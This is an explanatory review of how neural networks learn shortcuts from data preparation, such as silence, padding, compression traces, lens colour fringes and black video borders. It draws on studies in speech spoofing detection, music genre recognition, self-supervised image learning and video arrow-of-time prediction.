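# How neural networks learn shortcuts from data preparation: trimming, padding and edge cues in audio and images

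## What a preprocessing shortcut is and why a network learns it

In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021), Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell real speech from synthetic speech using only the length of the silence before the first word in each recording. The network reached up to 85% accuracy.

The silence came from how people had prepared the recordings. Engineers who build speech synthesisers usually trim the pauses from their training material, because pauses of arbitrary length make a synthesiser harder to train. The resulting synthetic speech starts almost immediately, whereas the recordings of real speakers kept their pauses. People prepare nearly every collection of sounds or pictures in similar ways before a classifier (a program that assigns each input to a class) learns from it. They cut recordings to one length, crop and resize pictures,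 compress files and even out loudness. Most of this is unavoidable, because many networks accept only inputs of a fixed size and storage costs money. But when these steps leave different marks on different classes, a network can learn to identify the classes by those marks and still score well on tests.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training and test data but is not what the task is about, so a classifier that relies on it fails when conditions change. A preprocessing artefact is a trace left by the preparation of the data, not a property of the person, animal or object recorded. An edge cue is information at the start, end or border of a recording or image, such as leading silence, a cut point or a black frame. These categories overlap, but an artefact need not be an edge cue or a shortcut. Compression leaves traces all over a picture, and an artefact that is equally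 common in every class does not help a classifier predict the label.

A preprocessing artefact differs from label leakage, in which the label itself, or something derived from it, gets into the input. Leakage can come from a file name containing the word "fake", or from a field that a clinic fills in only after the diagnosis, and removing that name or field from the input fixes it. A preprocessing artefact correlates with the label because the classes were processed differently. It is much harder to remove because it is in the same samples or pixels as the signal.

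Preprocessing artefacts differ from cues that belong to the scene. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of a classifier that should separate waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies but uses the background instead. The survey calls this correlation world-induced because waterbirds really do spend more time on water. If only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, the correlation would be sampling-induced, meaning that it came from how someone assembled the dataset. Preprocessing artefacts are also sampling-induced. A water background remains weak evidence for a waterbird in anyone's photographs, while an artefact is evidence only as long as the same pipeline produces the data.

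Shortcuts are harder to distinguish from intended features when the task is to detect fakes, because some traces of processing are exactly what the detector should find. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) divides the contents of a fake recording with this in mind. Intrinsic traces of synthesis, such as phase errors from the vocoder (the component that generates the waveform), are the intended feature. Characteristics of a particular production pipeline, such as unnatural pauses or a fixed peak level, are possible shortcuts. Effects of the telephone line or the audio format can appear in both real and fake speech. Müller and colleagues accept the faint background noise in silences as legitimate evidence, since a synthesiser may not imitate it perfectly, and object only to the silences' uneven duration.

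### The traces that each step can leave

A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second. Some networks take this list directly, but many others take a spectrogram. To make one, software cuts the waveform into short frames, measures how much energy each frame has at each frequency, and places the results side by side. Time runs from left to right, frequency runs from bottom to top, and brightness shows energy. A spectrogram is in effect a picture whose left and right borders are the start and end of the recording, so edge cues in audio resemble edge cues in images.

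Trimming removes the start or end of a recording, usually where the energy is below a set threshold. The trimmed recordings can differ between classes in length, in leftover silence, and in whether the first sound starts softly or abruptly. The same threshold can affect recordings differently. In a noisy recording, the background may never fall below the threshold, so the software trims nothing, while a clean studio recording loses the silence at its ends and perhaps a quiet first consonant.

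Recordings still differ in length after trimming, so Rubio and colleagues adjust theirs to 64,600 samples, about four seconds. This cuts off the end of longer recordings, possibly in the middle of a word, and requires padding for shorter ones. Every way of padding is visible in the data. Zeros are the easiest to see, because a microphone in a silent room still produces small non-zero values. A run of exact zeros therefore marks a padded file, and the length of the run shows how long the original was. Repeating the recording until it fills the space leaves a seam at each repetition.

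Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, and they also pad the image internally with zeros so that the filters can reach its edge. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) points out that these zeros let a network encode how far a pixel lies from the border. If cropping always puts the object in the middle, the network can use that distance as a hint about what the pixel shows.

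Cropping can also leave a cue at the edge of an image. In *Seeing Why* (2026), a study of quantum and optical image classifiers, the leopard pictures had a dark top row, with a mean brightness of 50, compared with 88 one row lower and 150 in the other classes. For a typical leopard picture, 89% of the net evidence behind one model's decision lay in a border two pixels wide that covered 23% of the area. When the researchers filled the border with each picture's own average, accuracy on leopards fell to 10% and overall accuracy fell from 62% to 47%. They then trimmed 4% from every side and retrained with random crops added, and the border's share of the evidence fell to 17%. They acknowledge that they noticed the dark row in the test pictures and chose the trim using those same pictures, so scores on that set are no longer quite independent. These models are not ordinary neural networks, but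 they still learned a shortcut from a flaw in the data.

Resizing an image computes new pixels from old ones by interpolation, and the result depends on the original size. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) use this to explain a puzzling result from Liu and He, who trained a network to identify which of three web image collections a picture came from. Their network was right 84.7% of the time, and a tiny network with 7,000 parameters was right 72.4% of the time. Twenty human experts averaged 45.4%, and guessing would give 33%. The collections differ in native resolution, and resizing every picture to one format leaves traces of that difference. When Saleknia and Sabokrou instead grouped the pictures by content, using features from the vision model DINOv2, the groups matched the collections at close to chance level. They concede that DINOv2 may miss some differences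 in content, so the true match could be somewhat higher.

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the detail within each block, which leaves a grid in the decoded pixels. To train networks that estimate how far a photograph has been rotated, researchers normally rotate upright JPEG photographs, and the grid rotates with the picture. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) reports that networks trained to choose among angle classes on COCO, a large photograph collection, used the rotated grid, which inflated their lead over networks that predicted the angle as a continuous number. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports a related failure in which a detector of generated images, trained on JPEG-compressed data, classified images by their compression traces.

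Masking blanks out part of an image, such as the text printed on a scan or everything outside an organ. The outline of the blank area can reveal the size and shape of what it covers or surrounds. If images in one class are masked more often than others, the presence of a blank area alone predicts the class.

Loudness normalisation multiplies a recording by a constant so that its peak or average energy reaches a fixed value. If only one class was normalised, a network can predict the label from the highest sample in the file. Normalisation also amplifies background hiss more in quiet recordings than in loud ones. A careless normalisation step can cause clipping, the flattening of peaks that exceed the range a recorder or file format can hold. Clipping distorts the waveform without changing its duration, unlike cutting, which shortens a recording and leaves the remaining samples unchanged.

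### Why a random split does not show the problem

Developers usually prepare all their data, shuffle it, and set aside a random part for testing. They do this to detect networks that have merely memorised their training examples. But because the test and training data come from the same distribution, any artefact predicts the label about as well in the test data as it did in training.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the first general account of shortcut learning, grouping failures that researchers had studied separately under names such as dataset bias and covariate shift. Its toy example uses pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A plain three-layer network classified new pictures with the same layout very well but did no better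 than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location. At least three rules solve the original task: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on similar pictures can't show which rule a network has learned, and nothing in the training data indicates that people intended it to use shape.

An out-of-distribution test, which uses data collected or prepared differently, separates the rules. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used JPEG compression to compare this kind of test with one that matches the training data. The researchers took ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and randomly assigned each class one of 22 compression settings. They then recompressed the training pictures, varying the probability that a picture received its class's setting instead of a random one, and trained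 a common image network, ResNet50, on each version. As the link between class and setting grew stronger, accuracy rose on test pictures compressed in the same way but fell on the original test pictures, so a developer with only the matching test set would have seen steady improvement.

The experiment's strong links between class and compression were artificial, and weak links caused no noticeable drop in performance. In unmodified ImageNet, the association between the two has a Cramér's V of 0.047, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). So the experiment establishes the mechanism but is weaker evidence of how much compression harms ordinary ImageNet models.

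A fall in accuracy on new data also does not prove that a network has learned a shortcut, because a bad telephone line makes speech harder to classify for any detector, including one that uses the right features. Rubio and colleagues call this domain shift. They speak of a shortcut only when an artefact is associated with the label in the training data and the network's internal representation still depends on that artefact once the intrinsic traces of synthesis are held fixed.

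Researchers usually score fake-speech detectors by equal error rate (EER). A detector assigns each recording a number, and recordings above a chosen threshold count as real. Raising the threshold lets fewer fakes through but rejects more real speech. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misclassifies equal percentages of real and fake recordings. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better. The silence-only network of Müller and colleagues had an EER of 15.1%, and a reader couldn't tell from that figure alone that the network never received any speech.

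Reliance on unintended cues is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early twentieth century. Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to small involuntary movements by the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not, a difference that more tests with the questioner in view would not have revealed.

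### Two features, worked through

Suppose real and fake recordings are equally common and a detector can use two features. The intended feature indicates the correct class 80% of the time, and the artefact does so 95% of the time. The two features are independent given the class, so within each class, an error in one doesn't change the probability of an error in the other.

If the two features make errors independently, their odds multiply, so the logarithms of the odds add. Each feature therefore gets a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right: ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the intended feature and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the artefact. The best possible classifier adds a feature's weight if the feature indicates "real", subtracts it if the feature indicates "fake", and predicts "real" if the total is positive and "fake" if it is negative. When the two features disagree, the classifier's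 prediction matches the artefact, because 2.94 is larger than 1.39.

| Intended feature | Artefact | Share of recordings | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 76% | right |
| wrong | right | 19% | right |
| right | wrong | 4% | wrong |
| wrong | wrong | 1% | wrong |

The classifier scores 95%, the same as it would using the artefact alone. The intended feature changes its confidence (98.7% when the two features agree, 82.6% when they disagree) but never changes its decision.

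If the artefact becomes random, as it might when a new supplier prepares the recordings, it agrees with the intended feature half the time, and the classifier is right in 80% of those cases. In the other half, the classifier follows the artefact and is right in only 20%. Its overall accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as guessing, though the intended feature alone would still give 80%. When the two disagree, the classifier's confidence is still 82.6%, even though most of those decisions are now wrong.

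Any method that makes the best use of the training data will arrive at the same weights, so the result doesn't depend on a defect in neural networks. More evidence of the intended kind helps, but slowly. Two more independent features of 80% reliability would bring the combined weight to 4.16, enough to outweigh the artefact, but only when all three features point to a different answer from the artefact.

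### Why easy features win even when they are worse

In the example, the artefact was the better predictor. Networks can also rely on a cue that predicts only as well as the intended feature, or worse, if it is easier to extract. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the "Principle of Least Effort" in linguistics, the tendency of speakers to shorten what they say. They add that what counts as easy depends on the combination of the network's architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Architecture can prevent a network from using a shortcut at all. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used location in the star and moon task.

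*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a widely used demonstration by Shah and colleagues from 2020. Each example joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph did not change their output. Larger networks, regularisation, ensembles and adversarial training did not remove this reliance.

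*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it. In the paper's artificial data, the core feature was right 90% of the time. A second feature was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times as strong in the input, and networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and it grew with depth. In an image version, where the colour of a circle and the colour of a square both indicated the class, a ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger shape even when it was the less reliable cue. By this definition, a long stretch of silence or a broad black frame is a very available feature.

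Hermann and colleagues explain the bias with the neural tangent kernel, which approximates how a very wide network learns. Its eigenfunctions are the patterns such a network can learn, and each has an eigenvalue that governs how strongly it influences learning. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, find that shortcut features have larger eigenvalues when they come from unequal numbers of examples, and that their influence persists after training. They find this in linear networks too, which is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' account because the two papers study different causes. Lim and colleagues study features that dominate because most examples share them, whereas Hermann and colleagues study features that dominate because they are easy to extract.

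Papers differ on what makes a cue easy for a network to learn. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that networks first learn whatever varies most across the raw data. In its coloured digits, where colour matched the label 90% of the time, colour accounted for about 25% of the total variance. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks rely on a few coarse, low-frequency cues even though the many fine-grained ones predict better. Silence and black frames would count as easy by either measure, but compression traces, which are faint and fine-grained, would not. Even so, the ResNet50 models of Stojnić and colleagues carried clear information about compression after two of their five blocks of layers. The model trained on ordinary ImageNet lost some of this information in the deeper layers, while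 the one trained with a strong link between class and compression kept it to the end. It seems that nobody can yet predict from an artefact's appearance whether a network will learn it easily.

The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to write down the rule, plus the number of examples N times the bits per label that its errors cost. A simple shortcut is cheap to write down and a better but more complex rule is dear, so the complex rule wins only when

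N > (extra bits for the complex rule) / (bits saved per label).

Suppose a shortcut predicts the label correctly 95% of the time and a better rule does so 97% of the time. Encoding each label takes about 0.286 bits with the shortcut and 0.194 bits with the better rule. If the better rule itself takes 10,000 more bits to write down, it gives a shorter total description only when there are more than roughly 109,000 examples.

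This helps against preprocessing artefacts only when the intended feature is the more predictive one. In the worked example it was less predictive, at 0.72 bits per label against 0.29 for the artefact, so each additional recording from the same pipeline increases the artefact's advantage. Marty and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, a cue that is highly predictive but complicated. Their test images include random patterns in the rightmost column of pixels, which a network has to memorise one by one. In their theory, a small dataset keeps the network from learning such a cue, but a large enough one leads the network to learn it.

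## 2014 to 2018: the first controlled demonstrations in music, images and video

Between 2014 and 2018, researchers working on music, images and video began to check high scores by changing one property of their data and measuring the scores again. Such a change is called an intervention. If changing a property that should not matter makes the score collapse, the system depended on that property.

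### Music: tempo and inaudible sound

Music information retrieval develops software to search, sort and describe music. A standard task is assigning a genre or dance rhythm to a short excerpt, and by the early 2010s some systems seemed to do this as accurately as people. Bob Sturm, then at Aalborg University Copenhagen, doubted that they were recognising the music. In *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition* (2012), he rebuilt two leading systems, examined the excerpts to which each repeatedly gave the same wrong label, and tested how equalisation, the adjustment of treble and bass, affected their performance.

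In *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (2014), Sturm published a general method for identifying systems that appear to perform a difficult human task but rely on shortcuts. He called such a system a "horse", after Clever Hans. He reported two experiments in which three leading systems achieved excellent scores without using musical knowledge.

These demonstrations change something that should not affect the right answer. *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, Sturm's account for general readers, describes a system that identified seven rhythms with 88% accuracy. Each rhythm label in the dataset was strongly correlated with tempo, so a program that could measure only tempo would have appeared to recognize rhythm. Sturm then slightly changed the tempo of the test recordings. The correct labels stayed the same, since a slightly faster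 waltz is still a waltz, but the system did no better than chance.

Sturm also tested a system that recognised ten genres with 82% accuracy. He used a program to compose music at random and kept the pieces that the system rated as perfect examples of a genre, such as disco. Listeners could not recognise any of the genres. This is weaker evidence than the tempo experiment, which left the recordings almost unchanged. Random compositions are unlike anything in the training data, and a long enough search may well find strange inputs that a classifier mislabels even if it uses sensible features on real music.

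In *On horses in MIR* (2014), a message to fellow researchers, Sturm wrote that the usefulness of a "horse" depends entirely on the application, so he did not mean the word as an insult. A program that sorts dance music by tempo may be good enough for someone whose collection has the same link between tempo and rhythm. The researcher Thibault Langlois replied that the datasets were mostly at fault. He suggested training on a very large separate collection and using the standard one only for testing.

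Later work supports Langlois's point that the data matter. In *El Caballo Viejo*, Sturm, Kereliuk and Larsen recall that small changes of tempo had greatly affected their systems trained on BALLROOM, a music dataset. They then used the Latin Music Dataset, which is 4.5 times larger and doesn't seem to have a strong relationship between tempo and label. Whether tempo is a useful shortcut can therefore depend on the dataset, even when the task sounds the same.

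In *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems* (2016), Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar found a cue that, unlike tempo, listeners cannot hear. They examined systems that Andén and Mallat had built for GTZAN, a collection of music excerpts of about 30 seconds in ten genres. Andén and Mallat had reported accuracies between 80.9% and 91.4%, among the best for the collection.

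These systems described the sound with a scattering transform. A first bank of filters splits the recording into frequency bands, a second measures how the energy in each band rises and falls, and more layers can follow. Rodríguez-Algarra and Sturm (2015), in *Re-evaluating the Scattering Transform*, note that its designers made it insensitive to shifts in time and small deformations, and that Mallat likened its features to the first layers of a trained convolutional network. The classifier was a support vector machine, which learns boundaries between classes from fixed features, so these systems were not neural networks in the usual sense.

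Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues began by reading the code. They found that 12 of the 85 filters in the first bank were centred below 20 Hz, roughly the lower limit of human hearing. That alone did not show that the classifier used the inaudible bands, so they ran three experiments.

The first changed how they divided the recordings. GTZAN contains repeated and distorted recordings, and a random split can put copies of one recording, or songs by one artist, on both sides. The researchers removed 70 faulty recordings, then assigned 640 to training and 290 to testing by hand so that no artist appeared in both. With the simplest scattering features, accuracy fell from 79.20% on the random split to 54.96% on this cleaned one. (These accuracies are averages over the ten genres, and guessing gives 10%.)

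The second experiment replaced the support vector machine with a decision tree, which makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, each based on a single feature. A tree is easier to inspect, and the researchers could train it on any subset of features. Trained on only the 12 inaudible bands, the tree was an artefact-only baseline, a classifier that receives only the suspected cue, like the silence-only network of Müller and colleagues. It reached 60.40% accuracy on the random split, close to what Tzanetakis and Cook had reported for GTZAN in 2002, and 22.47% on the cleaned split. Frequencies below 20 Hz therefore predicted the genre labels, but much less well once the researchers had accounted for the repeated recordings and artists.

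In the third experiment, they returned to the support vector machines and, without retraining them, filtered the test recordings to weaken everything below 20 Hz by at least 30 decibels. They could not hear any difference between the filtered and original recordings.

| Features | Random split: original | Random split: filtered | Cleaned split: original | Cleaned split: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
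| Spectrogram with its changes over time | 78.00% | 39.20% | 53.29% | 30.09% |
| Scattering, one layer | 79.20% | 31.60% | 54.96% | 22.42% |
| Scattering, two layers | 88.00% | 50.80% | 66.46% | 44.47% |
| Time-frequency scattering | 87.20% | 62.40% | 68.49% | 55.11% |
| Adaptive time-frequency scattering | 85.60% | 64.80% | 68.61% | 44.52% |
| Scattering, three layers | 83.60% | 64.80% | 68.32% | 53.16% |

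Every system lost accuracy, and the one with single-layer scattering features lost almost 48 percentage points on the random split. The systems clearly depended on inaudible sound, but it is less clear how much of their original accuracy came from it. The features are logarithms of energy, so a cut of 30 decibels shifts the 12 inaudible ones far, to values that may never have appeared in training. The support vector machine compares recordings across all features at once, so 12 unusual values can disturb the comparison even when the other 73 are informative.

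The cleaned split gives some reason to suspect that filtering lowered accuracy partly because the filtered recordings were unlike the training data. On that split, the inaudible bands alone allowed only 22.47% accuracy, yet filtering them out lowered the single-layer system's accuracy by about 33 points. Retraining on filtered recordings would have separated the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar input. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues recommend removing these frequencies before training, but they don't report the result of doing so.

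They also found that the faulty split and the inaudible sound were separate problems, though they interacted. With single-layer features, cleaning the split improved recognition of classical music and worsened recognition of country, while filtering out the inaudible sound did the reverse.

The experiments do not show where the inaudible sound came from. It may have come from the way people collected the recordings for GTZAN, in which case it is not a property of the genres. The feature software might also have contributed, because it padded each recording with mirrored copies of itself before filtering and discarded the surplus afterwards. The 2016 study did not vary this step, so the effect of the padding is unknown.

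### Images: patch borders and lens colours

Carl Doersch, Abhinav Gupta and Alexei Efros found shortcuts while designing a training task, whereas the music researchers had been examining finished systems. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015), they wanted a network to learn about objects from unlabelled photographs. They cut two square patches from a photograph and trained the network to predict which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first (above, below, left, right or one of the four diagonals), so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

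Nobody has to label the answers to this puzzle, because the software that cuts the patches records where they came from. Researchers hoped that a network could do well only by learning what objects look like, for instance that wheels are found below car windows, and that it could then use this knowledge for other tasks, such as finding objects in new photographs. A network that relied on a shortcut would not serve this purpose, even if it scored 100% on the puzzle.

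The researchers had already rejected an easier version of the task, in which a network decides whether two patches come from the same photograph. The network could have solved that version by comparing colour and lighting. Taking both patches from one photograph removed that cue but left another, the border between them.

If two patches cut from a photograph touch, the image continues across their shared border. A horizon or table edge that leaves one patch enters the next at the same height, and textures such as grass match on both sides. A network can then find the right arrangement by comparing borders, without recognizing what the picture shows. These matching borders are an edge cue created by cutting the photograph.

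Doersch and colleagues left a gap of 48 pixels between patches 96 pixels wide to break up continuous textures, but a long straight line could still cross the gap. If the gap were fixed, the network could predict from the line's angle where it would reappear. So they also shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels in each direction, which made the alignment less reliable.

This was not enough. Some of the patches that the network treated as similar came from the same place in their photographs, whatever they showed. The explanation was chromatic aberration, in which a lens focuses different colours slightly differently. In some cameras, this shrinks the green part of the image slightly toward the centre, relative to the red and blue parts. Objects therefore have thin green and magenta fringes, whose direction and width depend on where the object is in the frame.

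A network that detects the fringes can locate each patch in the photograph separately. It can then work out the patches' relative position from these two locations, without comparing their content or borders. The gap and the random shifts do not remove this cue, because it is inside each patch.

To check this explanation, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the horizontal and vertical position of a single patch. It did poorly on most photographs. On the tenth of photographs where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting the best results makes the network look somewhat more accurate than it was. Removing the colour cue raised the error on the best tenth to 0.321, which is more convincing evidence that the network used that cue.

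They removed the cue by changing the colours. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and the difference between green and magenta lies along the direction a = (−1, 2, −1). The researchers multiplied every pixel by the matrix

B = I − aᵀa / (aaᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a pixel unchanged. The second term removes the part of the colour that lies along a. For example, a greenish pixel with values (100, 150, 100) has a component of −100 + 300 − 100 = 100 along a. Dividing by aaᵀ, which is 6, and subtracting that multiple of a gives about (117, 117, 117), a neutral grey. After this step, the green value of every pixel is the average of its red and blue values.

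The change is almost invisible to a person. Some information about position remained, as the error of 0.321 was still below 0.371. One reason may be that red and blue can still differ from each other. A more drastic alternative was to keep one randomly chosen colour channel in each patch and replace the other two with faint noise, so that the network had no second colour to compare it with.

Both remedies gave similar results when the researchers reused the trained network to detect objects in the Pascal VOC 2007 photographs. Mean average precision, a detection score where higher is better, was 45.7% after the colour projection and 46.3% after dropping channels. The same design scored 39.8% without this first stage of training, and a network first trained on human labels scored 54.2%. The network therefore learned something useful about objects from the task, but how much harm the fringes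 would have done can't be judged from these scores, because the paper gives no detection score for a network trained with the fringes left in.

With the precautions in place, the network chose the correct one of the eight positions 38.4% of the time, and people do about as well. Accuracy inside objects was practically the same, at 39.2%, although the researchers had expected the task to be easier there. For cars, accuracy rose to 45.6%. So the network may have been using the layout of whole scenes nearly as much as the parts of objects, which is still a legitimate use of the picture.

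Each of these remedies dealt with a cue that someone had already identified. Later researchers trained an adversarial network to remove such cues automatically.

### Video: black frames and camera movement

The colour fringes were one reason Wei, Lim and colleagues looked for similar cues in video in *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time* (2018). They trained a network to tell whether a clip was playing forward or backward. This task could in principle teach a network some physics and everyday knowledge, such as that water falls and that a shredder cuts paper into strips. As with the patches, nobody has to label the clips by hand, because software can reverse any clip.

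Their network received optical flow rather than the pictures themselves. Optical flow estimates how far and in which direction each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. The researchers gave the network every clip both forwards and backwards, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Wei and colleagues first checked the method on 15,000 simulated games of billiards, described in an extended version of their paper. In some games the balls slowed through friction, in others they lost energy in collisions, and in the rest they did neither. Without friction or energy loss, the motion is equally plausible forwards and backwards, and the network scored exactly 50%. It scored 97% with friction and 95% with energy loss in collisions. A score above 50% without either effect would have meant that something in the simulation or the software was revealing the direction.

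On UCF101, a popular collection of real video clips of human actions, the network correctly judged whether a clip was playing forward or backward 98% of the time. About 46% of the videos had black areas at the border. Compression had left some of these areas not quite black, and their faint brightness changed over time in a pattern that looked different in reverse. The flow software treated these changes as movement, so even a border with no real motion could indicate the direction of playback.

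Wei and colleagues set the border areas to zero in all the videos, then trained and tested the network again. Accuracy fell from 98% to 90%, so the network made five times as many errors without the border cues. Because the researchers retrained the network on the altered videos, unfamiliar input cannot explain the drop, as it might in the GTZAN filtering experiment.

To find out what the network was using now, they grouped the 1,000 test videos it classified most confidently by its internal features and estimated how the camera had moved in each. In some groups the camera consistently tilted down, and in others it zoomed in. People tend to follow such conventions when filming, so a clip that appears to zoom out is more likely to be reversed.

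About 73% of the UCF101 videos had significant camera motion. The researchers used software to shift and warp the frames until the background stayed still, but this worked well for only some videos. On this subset, accuracy was 88% before stabilisation and 75% after it. The starting point is 88% rather than 90% because the videos are different, so the two drops don't add up to a single fall from 98% to 75%.

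The second drop is also harder to interpret. Camera motion follows a convention that exists in the world, like the water behind a waterbird, whereas an imperfectly black border is a trace of processing. The convention is reasonable evidence for spotting reversed film, but it is a shortcut here because the researchers wanted the network to learn how things move. Stabilisation may also have distorted some of the motion they wanted to keep, and the experiment has no control for that.

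The third possible cue was video compression. To save space, formats such as H.264 store many frames as changes from other frames, often earlier ones. This asymmetry in time might leave traces that reveal a video's direction. Nobody can undo the compression of an existing video, so Wei and colleagues collected 16,900 shots from 3,500 videos that were either uncompressed or compressed one frame at a time. They removed black borders and chose shots that they could stabilise well. Then they made two more versions of the collection, one encoded with H.264 forward and the other backward, and trained and tested on every combination of versions.

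| Trained on | Tested on original | Tested on H.264, forward | Tested on H.264, backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.1% | 58.2% | 58.6% |
| H.264, forward | 58.1% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| H.264, backward | 58.3% | 59.0% | 58.8% |

If a network trained on forward-encoded video had learned the codec's traces, it should have done well on other forward-encoded video and badly on backward-encoded video, where the traces are reversed. It scored 58.9% on forward-encoded video and 58.8% on backward-encoded video. All nine results lie within one percentage point of each other. If the researchers held out 30% of the shots for testing, as they did elsewhere, each result has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the differences are no larger than chance would produce.

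The scores are not far above 50%, so the network learned little from this collection. The low scores don't by themselves undermine the negative result, because an obvious codec cue could have raised them substantially. But the network received only optical flow from ten frames, and a network given the pixels might detect traces that the flow software discards.

Wei and colleagues conclude that people can build very large datasets from H.264 video without worrying about such signals. This goes slightly beyond their evidence, because they tested only one codec and one type of network. They had also first removed the black borders, where compression had revealed the direction of time, so the codec is harmless only for a dataset cleaned in the same way.

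They did clean their own videos, keeping 147,000 of about 1.7 million from the photo-sharing site Flickr and 58,000 of 266,000 from Kinetics, a collection of human actions. A network trained and tested on the cleaned Flickr videos was right 81% of the time, the same as people. On Kinetics, the network was right 79% of the time and people 83%. When they trained on one collection and tested on the other, accuracy fell to 73% on Flickr and 71% on Kinetics. Both figures are still well above chance, so much of what the network had learned applied to both datasets. Maps of the regions that influenced its decisions also suggest that it used sensible evidence, such as people walking, waterfalls and crawling babies.

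### One cue behind another

The 98% on UCF101 looks suspicious next to these human scores. People were right 81% to 93% of the time on the three real video collections used to test them, which did not include UCF101. The comparison is therefore loose, but a network that far outperforms people on a task about everyday events may be using something people can't see. High scores had also prompted Sturm's work on music. Doersch and colleagues instead noticed odd matches between patches, and would have missed the fringes if they had looked only at accuracy.

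In all three fields, removing one cue left another that a network could use. The cleaned GTZAN split still contained the inaudible frequencies, the gap between image patches did not remove the colour fringes, and blackening the borders of the videos did not remove the camera motion. When the easiest cue is removed, a network will not necessarily learn the intended feature, because the next easiest cue may be another shortcut. The 75% that remained on the stabilised UCF101 clips could therefore depend partly on cues that nobody had thought to remove.

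## 2019 to 2026: how padding and abrupt cuts reach a network's features

The black borders in the UCF101 videos became a strong cue only after the optical-flow program turned their faint flicker into apparent movement. Processing also changes the traces that cuts and padding leave in other data. A one-sample jump can spread across every frequency of a spectrogram, and padding at the end of a recording can change the features computed from its beginning.

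### Cuts and clicks

A speech waveform swings above and below zero many times a second, so cutting it at an arbitrary moment usually leaves it at a non-zero value. If zero padding follows, the waveform jumps from that value to zero within one sample, which listeners hear as a click.

A pure tone has one frequency, but a jump has energy at all of them. For a recording with 16,000 samples per second, a jump of height h has the following strength at frequency f:

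A(f) = h / (2 sin(πf / 16,000)).

The energy of the jump between the audio and the padding falls slowly as the frequency rises. It drops by only 14 decibels between 1,000 Hz and 8,000 Hz, the highest frequency that a recording sampled at 16,000 Hz can hold. In a spectrogram with 25-millisecond frames starting every 10 milliseconds, the jump lies inside two or three frames. Those frames have energy at every frequency, so the jump appears as a thin vertical line beside the empty padding.

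A short fade removes nearly all of this. Suppose the software lowers the sound to zero in equal steps over 10 milliseconds, or 160 samples. One jump of height h becomes 160 jumps of height h/160, one sample apart. At very low frequencies these small jumps still add up to the original one, but at high frequencies they are out of step and mostly cancel. The fade weakens the click by at least 30 decibels around 1,000 Hz and at least 41 decibels around 4,000 Hz, where its amplitude falls by a factor of more than 100.

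Cutting where the waveform crosses zero helps too, but less reliably. The waveform no longer jumps, but its slope still changes suddenly. For a 100 Hz tone, the energy this adds at 4,000 Hz is about 30 decibels lower than the energy added by a cut at the peak. Clipping also adds some high-frequency energy, because the slope changes suddenly where each flattened peak begins and ends.

These calculations show that a network could easily detect a click, but they don't show that any classifier has relied on one. Speech also contains sudden sounds, such as the burst of a "t" or "k", and a click would help a classifier only if people had cut one class more abruptly than the other. The experiments by Müller and colleagues, and those below, concern silence, runs of zeros and padding, not clicks.

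### Zeros and quiet rooms

Spectrograms usually show energy on a logarithmic scale, which makes the difference between digital zeros and a quiet room much larger than it sounds. Zero has no logarithm, so software replaces any power below a small floor with the floor value. A common floor is 10⁻¹⁰ of full-scale power, or −100 decibels, while the noise of a quiet room might be near −60 decibels. Even a 16-bit file that alternated between +1 and −1, the smallest non-zero values, would be at about −90 decibels.

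If the speech in the same recording is at −20 decibels, the room noise has a ten-thousandth of its power and the digital zeros have a hundred-millionth, so both are negligible on a linear scale. On the logarithmic scale, the room noise is 40 decibels below the speech, and the zeros are another 40 decibels below the room noise. A network that receives this spectrogram therefore gets a strong signal about a difference that nobody can hear. Setting a floor above the room noise would remove the difference, but also any real evidence in the noise.

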